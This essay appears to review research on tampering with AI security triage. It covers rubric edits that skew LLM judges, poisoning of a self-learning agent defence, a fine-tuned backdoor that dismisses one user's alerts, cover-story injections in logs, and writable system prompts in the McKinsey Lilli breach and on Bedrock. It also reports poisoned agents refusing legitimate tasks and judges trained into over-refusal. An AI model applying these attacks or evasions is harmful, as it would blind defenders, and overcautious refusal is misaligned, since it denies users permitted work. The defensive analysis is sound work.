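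Ding and colleagues also generated rubrics without any feedback on performance, and the ones they selected lowered the same judge's performance on the targets by 2.1 to 4.7 points. They take this as evidence that drift can arise without an attacker. But they still selected the candidate that did worst on the target, which weakens the evidence. The result shows how much damage sensible-looking rewording can do by chance, but not how much it usually does.

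### Reading the criteria, or changing the judge

The earlier arithmetic suggested that a SOC has to find a bad scoped exception by reading it, but the edits in the rubric study would be harder to find that way. Two language models and human reviewers compared the edited rubrics with the originals, without knowing which was which, and tended to prefer the edited ones. There were only 30 comparisons per evaluator in each setting. The language models were asked which rubric would give more reliable judgments, with no mention of possible tampering, but a SOC reviewer approving policy changes may ask roughly the same question.

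The edited text looks plausible because it changes the weight given to reasonable criteria. One edited rubric included instructions to favour directness and penalise unrequested explanation. The judge had to choose between responses suggesting a line for a startup founder to use at a party. With the original rubric, it agreed with the human label and chose the response that offered several phrasings, but with the edited rubric it chose the response that offered only one.

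A triage policy could drift in the same way. A sensible-sounding instruction to weigh direct evidence of harm above unusual circumstances could lead the system to underrate the payroll clerk's sign-in, which is suspicious mostly because it came from a hosting provider the clerk has never used.

Replacing the model would not remove the problem. Ding and colleagues gave the rubrics they had found with Qwen3-14B, unchanged, to two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. These judges lost 21.7 and 18.8 points on RMB, and between 2.1 and 7.0 points on the other three targets. When the researchers repeated the search with Gemma-3-12B as the original judge, they called the harmlessness results weaker and more mixed because they were measuring the gap between benchmark and target accuracy, but accuracy on the target itself fell in all twelve comparisons. An attacker might therefore develop an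 edit on one model and use it against a SOC that runs another.

The damage can also outlast the edit, because restoring the original rubric does not change models already trained under the edited one. Ding and colleagues trained models on the choices of a judge with an edited rubric and compared them with models trained on the original judge's choices. When the models had about eight billion parameters, a third-party judge preferred the responses of those trained under the edited rubric in only 23.9 to 43.1 per cent of comparisons. A SOC that trains a model on its past verdicts would face the same problem.

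Judges' verdicts change with the phrasing of their criteria even when nobody is attacking them, according to a review of research on rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. In one study they cite, crudely generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a test for judges from 55.6 per cent without a rubric to 42.9 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a useful warning about misconfigured policy, because someone who writes a detailed rule will normally assume that it is better than no rule.

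Applying the rubric results to alert ratings is an inference, because the judges chose between two pieces of text, whereas a triage system rates one event against evidence it may have to gather itself. A wrong preference also differs from a false negative, since one of the two responses has to win even when both are harmless. Similar drift in triage is still plausible, because in both cases a fixed model takes its criteria from editable text that the owner validates on a sample, but the rubric results do not show how large that drift would be. Experiments on security triage models, including poisoned ones, provide more direct evidence of its size.

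### Three partial remedies for rubric drift

Ding and colleagues tried three standard precautions. The table gives the accuracy that the edited rubric still cost on each target, in percentage points.

| Target domain | No precaution | Worked examples | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world requests | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
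| Harmlessness, RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The worked examples added to the judge's prompt were two or four decisions that followed the original rubric. They recovered 2.6 points on RMB and at most half a point elsewhere, and made the creative-writing result slightly worse. With Gemma-3-27B as the judge, two examples cut accuracy on real-world requests from 58.3 to 51.2 per cent. None of the examples came from the target domain, so they may have been too different from the affected cases to correct the judge.

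A majority vote among Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A vote helps when judges make different mistakes, but all three used the same edited rubric.

Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark helped most on three of the four targets but did not help on RMB. The RMB rubric that passed both benchmarks was as damaging as before, even though the judge's score on the second benchmark had risen from 86.9 to 89.2 per cent. The test was also fairly undemanding, because the researchers only chose again from existing rubrics. An attacker who knew about the second benchmark could search from the start for edits that satisfied both. Ding and colleagues recommend testing across more domains, checking how sensitive the verdicts are to changes in the rubric, and auditing individual cases.

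### A defence that learned too broad a rule

In the experiments described so far, someone edits the text directly. But some systems write their own rules from experience, which gives an attacker a way to influence policy without write access. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SED, built to protect AI agents. After each task, a language model reviews the record of the agent's actions. If it judges any of them harmful, another component writes a rule that gives its scope, the signs of a violation and the required response. SED files the rule among related ones and, before each new task, adds the most relevant rules to the agent's system prompt.

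Le and colleagues tested SED on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the material agents read contains hidden instructions. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, SED cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 49.0 to 0.42 per cent, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as it did without SED.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, then used SED's learning process to attack it. SED's original evaluation on AgentDojo used the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes to learn from. No such key exists in real use, so Noor and Jiang left the decision to SED's judge. They hid an instruction where an agent in a Slack workspace would read it. The instruction was to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent, a Nemotron model, did so. SED correctly judged the episode harmful and wrote a rule about it.

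SED could produce a rule that was too broad, treating membership changes in general as suspect, including those an authorised user had requested. A good rule would have told the agent to ignore only membership changes that came from untrusted content.

Noor and Jiang froze the memory, gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. With an unpoisoned SED memory, the agent completed all 50 tasks. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18 and refused at least one legitimate request in every repetition. The unpoisoned memory also contained a rule-writing episode from an ordinary attack, so the drop came from the poisoned membership episode, not from simply having a memory.

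The damage was narrow, and the agent still completed every unrelated task. The original kind of attack succeeded in none of 60 attempts, compared with six out of six in a single run without learned rules. The effect was smaller in a second batch of ten repetitions, where the poisoned agent completed 52 per cent of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36 per cent in the first, though every repetition again included a refusal. More poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule. Later harmless work brought the agent's success rate back up to about 60 to 65 per cent, but the rule stayed in memory.

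The attack depends on the agent following the hidden instruction. It also worked on gpt-oss-120b, though less consistently. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 ignored the instruction in every test, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted, but Noor and Jiang tested it less thoroughly. A SOC using a resistant model would be safe from this version of the attack, at least until someone found an instruction the model followed.

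### Five attempts that failed

Noor and Jiang also made five more direct attempts to corrupt SED. They tried to get an attacker's text into a stored rule, but SED described the attack in general terms and left the text out. They filled the memory with extra entries to crowd out a useful rule, but SED still retrieved it because it selects rules by relevance. They also added related rules, hoping SED would merge them into something unsafe, and SED kept or strengthened the protection.

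The remaining two attempts targeted the judge. One used forged logs and receipts to make it look as if a harmful action had succeeded, but this did not fool the judge in any of ten cases. The other split a harmful result into several innocent-looking steps, which did not get past the judge in any of three cases.

These results are encouraging but rest on few trials. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true attack success rate as high as about one in four, and three failures rule out very little. If the forged receipts had worked, they would have taught SED a false restriction, so they did not test whether an attacker could make it more lenient. The attacker had no write access to the stored rules in any of the five attempts, so the results do not show what happens after someone breaks into a prompt store.

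SED could also learn bad rules without an attacker. In controlled trials, its judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. SED could then write a needlessly strict rule. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens, so the trials show only that it can. A rule learned this way resembles a misconfigured internal policy, except that no administrator made the mistake and no change ticket records it.

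### Checking a rule before storing it

Noor and Jiang tried two ways to stop SED from learning rules that are too broad. The simpler one, which they took from an earlier defence called Membrane, gives the rule-writing component a harmless example alongside the harmful episode. The harmless example indicates what the rule should still allow, but a person has to supply it.

The paper's own method, the *broadness-check gate*, generates its examples automatically. When SED proposes a rule, a model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action. The gate checks whether the rule restricts that action regardless of who asked for it, and whether it would block any of the eight requests. If the rule fails either test, SED has up to two chances to narrow it. The gate accepts a new version if it passes both tests and still detects the original attack. If no version qualifies, SED keeps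 the narrowest one that still detects the attack, and the gate logs the case.

| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SED | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness-check gate | 88% | 60% |

None of the 60 attacks in each condition succeeded. Neither method was clearly better overall, and each did better with one of the two agents. On one awkward task, adding several people at once, the Nemotron agent succeeded in eight of ten repetitions with the gate and three of ten with the single example. This would be expected if a single example mainly protects the cases that resemble it.

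In the Nemotron runs, 15 of the 25 proposed rules already accounted for who had made the request. The gate narrowed nine more, and one stayed too broad. Even when the rule was correct, the agent sometimes applied it too cautiously and refused requests that looked like the attack. A reviewer who checked only the text of the rule would have missed these failures.

The gate has an advantage over the second benchmark in the rubric study because it generates its cases from the proposed rule, so they test situations where that rule is likely to cause problems. A benchmark's cases are fixed, and an edit can do damage in situations they don't cover. The gate's task was also easier, since SED's rules were too broad by accident, whereas the damaging rubrics came from a search for edits that would pass a test.

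For triage, the check would also have to include alerts that a rule should still escalate. Before accepting a rule that closes Cloudflare tunnel alerts from student residences, for instance, a SOC would need examples of malicious tunnels to test it against. Noor and Jiang did not test this version of the check.

### Why one judge got worse and the other defence got stricter

The two studies seem to have opposite results. Ding and colleagues' edits made a judge less accurate, whereas the poisoned SED still stopped the attack but also stopped legitimate work. The contrast comes partly from the measurements. Accuracy counts every disagreement with the human labels, so the 27.9-point loss doesn't show whether the judge became too lenient or too strict.

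Where Ding and colleagues give a direction for the change in harmlessness judgements, it is towards strictness. When asked whether they cheat at games, one assistant simply denied it and another explained why cheating is unfair. The human label favoured the explanation, and so did the judge using the original rubric. Under the edited rubric, the judge chose the denial because it engaged less with the question. Models trained on the choices made under the edited rubric refused too many harmless requests. Neither study therefore documents a safety system that became more lenient.

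The attackers also had different kinds of access. In the rubric study, the editor wrote the criteria and could keep trying edits until one had the desired effect. In the SED study, the attacker could only cause an event, and SED wrote the rules.

SED's design limited the kind of mistake it could make. According to Le and colleagues, it stores nothing from episodes that its judge considers harmless, so a missed attack leaves the memory unchanged. A wrong lesson can add a restriction, but the system has no ordinary way to learn a permission. Only a faulty merger of existing rules could loosen the policy, and that was one of the attempts that failed.

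Other work that Noor and Jiang discuss fits this explanation. In tests of Membrane, when 20 per cent of the material was poisoned entries, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent. By contrast, the SkillPoison attack works on agents that learn from their successes. It removes the context that made an action acceptable, and the agent later repeats the action where it does harm.

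A triage memory can resemble either kind of system. The email agent that Microsoft documented in May 2026 accepts lessons that certain messages are malicious and lessons that certain messages are not, and the second kind is a permission. SED resisted the five direct attacks, but that gives little reassurance about such a memory, because SED never stored permissions that an attacker could widen.

Excessive strictness could also lower ratings indirectly. If a learned rule flooded a SOC with false alarms, an administrator might raise the escalation threshold or write a broad exception to clear the queue. The SED experiments ended with the refusals, and Noor and Jiang did not study how the people who received them would respond.

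## Experiments on security triage models

Tests of tampering with triage models need a baseline, because a system that nobody has tampered with also misses attacks.

### How often untampered systems miss attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a benchmark from recorded computer and network activity. They replayed a four-day scenario through Wazuh, open-source software that collects security logs and raises alerts, and sampled 1,247 alerts. An attack had caused 225 of them, and the other 1,022 were benign. Each triage system received one alert at a time and had to search the logs itself before escalating or dismissing the alert.

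The researchers compared five common ways of organising such an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the simplest, the model runs up to three searches and then answers. In ReAct, it uses each result to choose the next search. Self-Consistency takes a majority vote from three ReAct investigations. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its draft verdict, and in Chain-of-Verification, it writes and answers questions to check the draft.

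The simplest approach did best, but it still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4 per cent). Self-Consistency missed 54.2 per cent. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2 per cent, although it processed more than six times as much text as the simplest approach. The published scores imply that the simplest approach made only about one needless escalation, so an analyst who reviewed only its escalations would have seen almost no errors.

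In the transcripts, systems often took an empty search as a sign that the activity was harmless, when they may have searched for the wrong thing. ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. Four of the five approaches found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Self-review also introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

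Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these faults. One agent, the Strategist, chooses the searches and commits to a verdict with supporting evidence. A second agent, which cannot see the Strategist's reasoning, challenges the verdict. A third agent, the Judge, decides the case or asks for another round of searches. The Judge can dismiss an alert only with evidence that the activity is harmless or after a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

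AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent) and made about 12 needless escalations. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other approaches, and cost about 11 cents per alert. The researchers had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. With those instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among 337 alerts from a second scenario.

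The first scenario is an odd test of triage because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the benign ones. A SOC that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and made no needless escalations, which is better than AIDA did. The agents didn't know this, so comparing them is still useful. But the 40 per cent figure mostly measures how often GPT-4.1 overlooked someone scanning a website for weaknesses, and the rate for stolen accounts could be quite different.

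Newer models also miss attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model decided which alerts to close. Of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31 and the more capable Gemini 4 closed 21.

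One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale also counted the attacks left with no open alert. This happened to 17 of 39 detected attacks with Flash-lite and 12 with Gemini 4. Both models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms. At this baseline miss rate, a SOC can infer almost nothing from one missed attack about whether someone has changed its policy.

### A model that dismisses one user's alerts

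Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular job. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical SOC that replaces its open-weight model with a fine-tuned version from outside because that version scores better on a benchmark. Whoever fine-tuned it has trained it to dismiss alerts about a user called Alice. This has the same effect as a malicious scoped exception, but it is stored in the model's weights, where no reviewer can read it.

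The researchers generated 1,000 simple alerts about suspicious processes, 850 benign and 150 malicious. They also generated 200 malicious alerts about Alice, all mislabelled as benign. They added 100 of these to the ordinary alerts to make the poisoned training data, and kept the other 100 for testing. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, both small enough to run on a SOC's own hardware.

| Version | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Qwen |
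|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen describe the poisoned model as an apparent improvement. It is much better than the untuned model but worse than the clean one, so it would look attractive only to a SOC that had no clean version to compare it with. Even 82.7 per cent is a poor score on this data, because about 85 per cent of the ordinary alerts are benign and a program that always answered "benign" would score the same.

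The researchers call the result a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger (here the name Alice) that changes what the model does. But every poisoned example was a malicious alert labeled benign, so a model could learn to call just Alice's alerts benign or to call alerts benign in general.

The accuracies suggest the second. The untuned Qwen model's 17.3 per cent and the poisoned models' 82.7 per cent add up to 100. That would happen if the untuned model called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert benign. The paper's split should have left 100 ordinary alerts for testing, but no whole number out of 100 gives 82.7 per cent. All the reported accuracies fit a set of 150 alerts, 26 of them malicious. This could be a coincidence, but giving every alert the same answer would also explain why two different models got identical scores.

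A simple control would be to give the poisoned models the same malicious alerts under other users' names. If the models flag those alerts but dismiss Alice's, her name works as a trigger. If they dismiss both, they have a general lean towards "benign". Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models rated other users' malicious alerts.

Whether testing would help a SOC depends on whether the model has learned a working trigger or calls everything benign. A model that calls everything benign fails the first known-answer alert that contains a real attack. A model with a working trigger, like any narrow exception, passes unless a test alert mentions Alice. The experiment therefore shows that poisoned fine-tuning can produce a model that misses attacks involving one user, but it doesn't show that the fault would survive an ordinary check.

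A model can also come to favour closing alerts without an attacker's influence. The clean Qwen model already dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts, and it was hardly more accurate than if it had labelled every alert "benign". Canale found a related problem when training another version of Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning, in which a formula scores the model's answers and training favours the high-scoring ones.

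The part of Canale's formula that scored these verdicts gave 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending it to review. It deducted 1 point for closing an attack and gave half a point for sending one to review. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, and sending it to review scores 0.5p. Closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, so the formula has an unwritten escalation threshold forty times the one in the earlier example with a cost ratio of 99.

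Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of attack alerts of types absent from its training data. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent across six runs. A second round of training on labelled examples, instead of reinforcement learning, reduced this to 13 per cent. Canale considers the formula's incentive a likely explanation, but the data can't confirm it. In another set-up, whose training data covered every attack type in the test, one run of reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27 to 16 per cent.

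### Instructions hidden in logs

Researchers have tested alert-content injection more than any of the routes to the policy. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) considers an attacker who can only send traffic to the company's public services. The attacker puts the text meant for the model in the same request as the attack.

The researchers tested four classes of planted text on gpt-4o-mini: direct commands to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and text made to look encoded. They combined these with three tasks (classifying a log, summarising it and recommending a response) and four set-ups, which gives 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs. The table gives the success rate with no defence, then the rate when the system was limited to a fixed set of answers.

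| Planted text | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Encoded appearance | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct commands never led the model to classify a malicious log as benign. This result also serves as a control, because the model could recognise these attacks with some irrelevant text attached. The 68 per cent for false authority therefore resulted from what the text claimed.

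Imitated structure had the most effect on summaries. In 96 per cent of cases the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, but it almost never gave an explicit verdict of "benign". A SOC that monitored only explicit verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Averaged over every task and class, the success rate was 26.6 per cent with no defence. It fell to 17.3 per cent when the prompt marked log fields as untrusted data, and to 13.2 per cent when a filter also removed suspicious phrases. Marking the fields and restricting the answers to a fixed set gave the lowest average, 11.8 per cent. For triage, however, marking alone worked better against false authority in the classification task, cutting the success rate to 15 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when the answers were also restricted. A false claim can still affect which of the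 permitted answers a model gives.

OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024, and results of this kind date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92 per cent of the time in the classification task when no defence was in place, but the actual rate was zero.

### Newer models and persistent attackers

No newer study repeats the 48 conditions exactly, but several test the same kind of attack. When Canale added fixed instruction-like text to fields that an attacker controls, the text led flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. *MARS* (2026), a study of malware analysis using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2, also found no clear change when instruction-like text appeared in the evidence. Removing the evidence fields that the study's fixed rules depended on did far more damage,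 cutting the share of malicious samples detected by 10 to 34 percentage points, depending on the method.

Canale let another model write the planted text, see the verdict and revise the text, which helped the attacker against Flash-lite but not against Gemini 4. Flash-lite had closed 19 of 46 attacks with no planted text. Of the remaining 27, it closed 22 per cent at the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 had closed four of 28 with no planted text. It closed 17 per cent of the other 24 at the first attempt and no more within four. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the site's engineers had approved the activity, and gave the model no orders. Telling the model to treat log fields as data does not help much, because a cover story is data and some real maintenance records look just like one.

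In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) ran SOC cases with and without planted text on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B. In the triage task, the models' severity ratings went from right to wrong in 19 to 25 per cent of cases when the planted text was present. The paper also reports "attack success" rates of up to 56 per cent, but these count every wrong answer to an attacked case, including cases the model also got wrong without the planted text. Claude got 34 of 64 attacked cases wrong, and it got 20 of those 34 wrong without the text too.

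Removing suspicious lines before the models read them made triage worse for all four, probably because this also removed useful evidence. A fixed rule that set the severity after the model had answered worked much better, cutting the share of cases spoiled by the text to between 5 and 8 per cent for Claude, Gemini and Grok. For Qwen, the reported share of spoiled cases is higher than the share of wrong answers, which is impossible if both describe the same cases. The rule matches particular words that fit the test scenarios, so it will probably work less well in a real SOC.

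Other studies found much higher success rates. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average, and 8.4 per cent still succeeded after several layers of defence. The attacks had four aims, including leaking data and taking over the output, so the average is not a rate of missed attacks. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. How often they carried out planted commands depended heavily on the model, ranging from none of the trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

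The attacker's text must also reach the model. Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs with a program, but a real log system may shorten or rewrite a field before the model reads it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, tests which attacker-written fields survive in a production system and influence the agents that read them.

These results suggest that crude planted commands now rarely work against strong models in triage, but plausible false explanations sometimes still do. The results don't support a single overall success rate.

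### How close these tests come to a changed policy

The injection experiments do not change the system's own instructions. Pandey and Bhujang's attacker cannot alter the system prompt, and Dai and Guerra-Manzanares explicitly keep the trusted instructions fixed. Their results show that a few words can make a model under-rate an attack even when the evidence is still in its input. The same words would probably have more effect in a policy rule, because developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than the data they read.

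Gemini 4's good results against fixed planted text are not evidence that it would resist a bad rule in its system prompt. A model that follows its system prompt closely may ignore instructions in logs but still follow an altered policy.

None of these experiments measures how many attacks a triage system misses after someone tampers with its policy rules to make it more lenient. The closest is Canale's comparison of two rules for closing alerts. Under the ordinary rule, the system closed an alert if the model classified it as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. The stricter rule required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9 from the conventional software.

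| Flash-lite under each rule | Ordinary rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed | 31 of 59 | 17 of 59 |
| Detected attacks lost | 17 of 39 | 11 of 39 |
| False alarms reaching analysts per day | 2.7 | 7.3 |

Canale tightened the rule, but the table also shows the effect of loosening it. Replacing the stricter rule with the ordinary one would cause six more of the 39 attacks to be missed, and analysts would see 63 per cent fewer false alarms. Flash-lite gave identical verdicts when Canale repeated the run, so the difference very likely comes from the rule. The comparison covers one simulated period, and it changes two settings at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

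In Canale's full design, fixed rules have even more influence. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more, and those with certain rare and severe signals, go to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Over three simulated periods, these rules protected 102 of the 127 detected attacks from a wrong verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, though it missed four of 23 in three later periods. This design reduces the harm from a misled model but makes the rules a more valuable target.

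The protective severity rule in *StateFence* can also lower a rating. One part of the rule sets the severity to "high" when it finds signs that an attacker has taken over a computer in the finance department, even if the model had already answered "critical". The paper describes this behaviour, but an administrator who knew the rule only by its name, "high_floor", would expect it never to lower a rating.

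AIDA provides weak evidence that the wording of instructions affects detection. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, though it made five needless escalations instead of one. The other agents therefore did not produce the high detection rate. The Strategist's published prompt includes the sentence "Treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision." It also states that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation and that an empty search does not show an alert to be benign.

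Those sentences about cost and empty searches may account for much of the gap between AIDA and the approaches that missed 40 per cent or more, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test them separately. The Strategist could also make more searches than the simplest approach and received its results in a tidier form. Running the Strategist on the same labelled alerts with and without the sentences would show how many attacks a SOC could miss if someone deleted those few lines from the prompt.

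## Demonstrated access to stored prompts and safety settings

Deleting a line from a triage prompt requires write access to wherever the prompt is stored. Security researchers have reported gaining write access to the stored prompts of a chatbot at the consultancy McKinsey, and have shown which permissions would give it on Amazon's platform for AI applications. Such demonstrations show that someone in a given starting position could have reached the prompt, but not that an attacker did or that the model would have behaved differently afterwards. The research covers gaining access and, on Amazon's platform, editing the prompt, but it did not involve a triage tool.

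### The McKinsey chatbot

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 as an assistant for its staff, now more than 40,000 people. They use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients.

On 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, gained access to Lilli's database. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, describes an attack that started without a password or inside knowledge. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's programming interfaces, 22 of which accepted requests without a log-in. One of these saved users' searches to the database and was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which outside text becomes part of a database command. Lilli's developers had guarded against this in the contents of each field but not in the field names, and a widely used scanner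 missed the flaw. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the break-in took two hours and cost $20 in model usage.

CodeWall counted 46.5 million accessible chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The agent also found 95 configurations, including system prompts, for 12 types of model. According to CodeWall, the system prompts set out how Lilli answered questions and cited sources, and what it refused to do. CodeWall says these prompts were in the same database and the flaw allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request.

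CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. According to CodeWall, McKinsey closed the open interfaces the next day, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that the tool had a vulnerability and that McKinsey fixed it "within hours". McKinsey said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed confidential client information. McKinsey did not mention the prompts or say whether the flaw allowed write access.

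### How much of CodeWall's account stands up

McKinsey's statement confirms that the flaw was real. The rest of the account depends largely on CodeWall, which had a commercial reason to make the finding sound dramatic. Its article ends with an invitation to prospective customers. Price told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that he was the company's only employee. A person close to McKinsey told the same newspaper that the 728,000 files were stored separately from their names and were "never at risk".

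Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst who took no part in the test, considers the attack plausible. But in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026), Kiledjian objects that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between what its agent could reach, what it opened and what it took away. CodeWall published no screenshots and no evidence of the limits of the agent's permissions. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, also finds the kind of flaw credible and the exact counts unproven. D'Angelo's company, like CodeWall, sells AI testing.

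The missing evidence about permissions matters most for the prompts. A database can let an account add rows to one table but not change another. The flawed interface saved searches, so its account must have been able to write something. Whether it could also change the prompts depends on how McKinsey had set the account's permissions. CodeWall claims write access to the whole production database, but it describes no test edit to a prompt and says it limited its testing to verification. Editing a live prompt as a test would have been reckless, but without a reported test, the claim about changing prompts is less certain than the claim about reading data.

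Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended the article before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to dispute the passage about rewriting prompts and let it stand, which is some indirect support for the passage but doesn't confirm it.

The figure of 95 has also been exaggerated when repeated. The Stack quotes a security director at another company who refers to "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall lists the 95 configurations among the things its agent found beyond the database, and says separately that the database held Lilli's system prompts. It does not say how many prompts an outsider could have edited.

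### Would a changed prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall says that "a modified prompt leaves no log trail", because no file changes and no program behaves oddly. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* repeats the claim and adds that nobody would have noticed. The claim is fair for security tools that watch only files and running programs, since they don't check values in a database. But the request to change the prompt would have passed through a web server, an application and a database, each of which can keep records.

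| Record | What it could show | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log | The time, the sender's address and the interface used | Many servers don't log the body of a request, which may contain the new text |
| Application error log | Failed attempts to find the flaw | It shows the search for a way in, but perhaps not the edit |
| Prompt edit history | The editor, the date and both versions of the text | If the application writes this history, a command sent straight to the database bypasses it |
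| Database audit log | The command that changed the prompt | Administrators often have to turn this on, and it names the application's account |
| Backups | The prompt as it was on an earlier date | An edit that someone makes and reverses between two backups won't appear |

CodeWall's own account suggests that the attack could have left traces. Its agent needed fifteen rounds of trial and error, learning from the database's error messages each time, so an application that logged those errors would have had a record of the probing.

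An injected command runs under the application's database account, so the audit log would attribute a change to the prompt to Lilli itself. To find the outsider, an investigator would have to match the time of the change against the web server's log. Even without logs, a lasting change would be visible if someone compared the current prompt with a backup.

Kiledjian calls the "no log trail" claim too absolute for much the same reason. Whether a trail would exist depends on whether the company had turned on database auditing, kept versions of its configuration and looked for anomalies. McKinsey has not said which records Lilli kept. McKinsey's forensic finding doesn't settle the question, because investigators find "no evidence" both when complete logs show nothing and when the relevant logs don't exist.

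### Permission to edit on Amazon Bedrock

An attacker with the right permissions can change a prompt on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform for building applications on language models, without needing a programming mistake like the one in Lilli, which its owner could repair. In March 2026 Eli Shparaga, a researcher at the security company XM Cyber, described eight lines of attack on Bedrock in an article the company contributed to The Hacker News. Four of them involve settings that could hold part of a triage policy. The last column of the table is an inference, since XM Cyber's examples do not concern triage.

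| Setting | What it controls | XM Cyber's example of misuse | Possible effect in a triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed prompt | Instructions that several applications can share | Adding a link to the attacker's site to every answer | A lenient rule for certain sign-ins |
| Agent instructions | The standing instructions of one agent | Making the agent reveal its instructions and tools | An investigation that stops too early |
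| Flow condition | The test that decides which step comes next | Skipping an authorisation check | A higher escalation threshold |
| Guardrail | Filters on what goes into and comes out of the model | Lowering the filters' thresholds | Less protection against alert-content injection |

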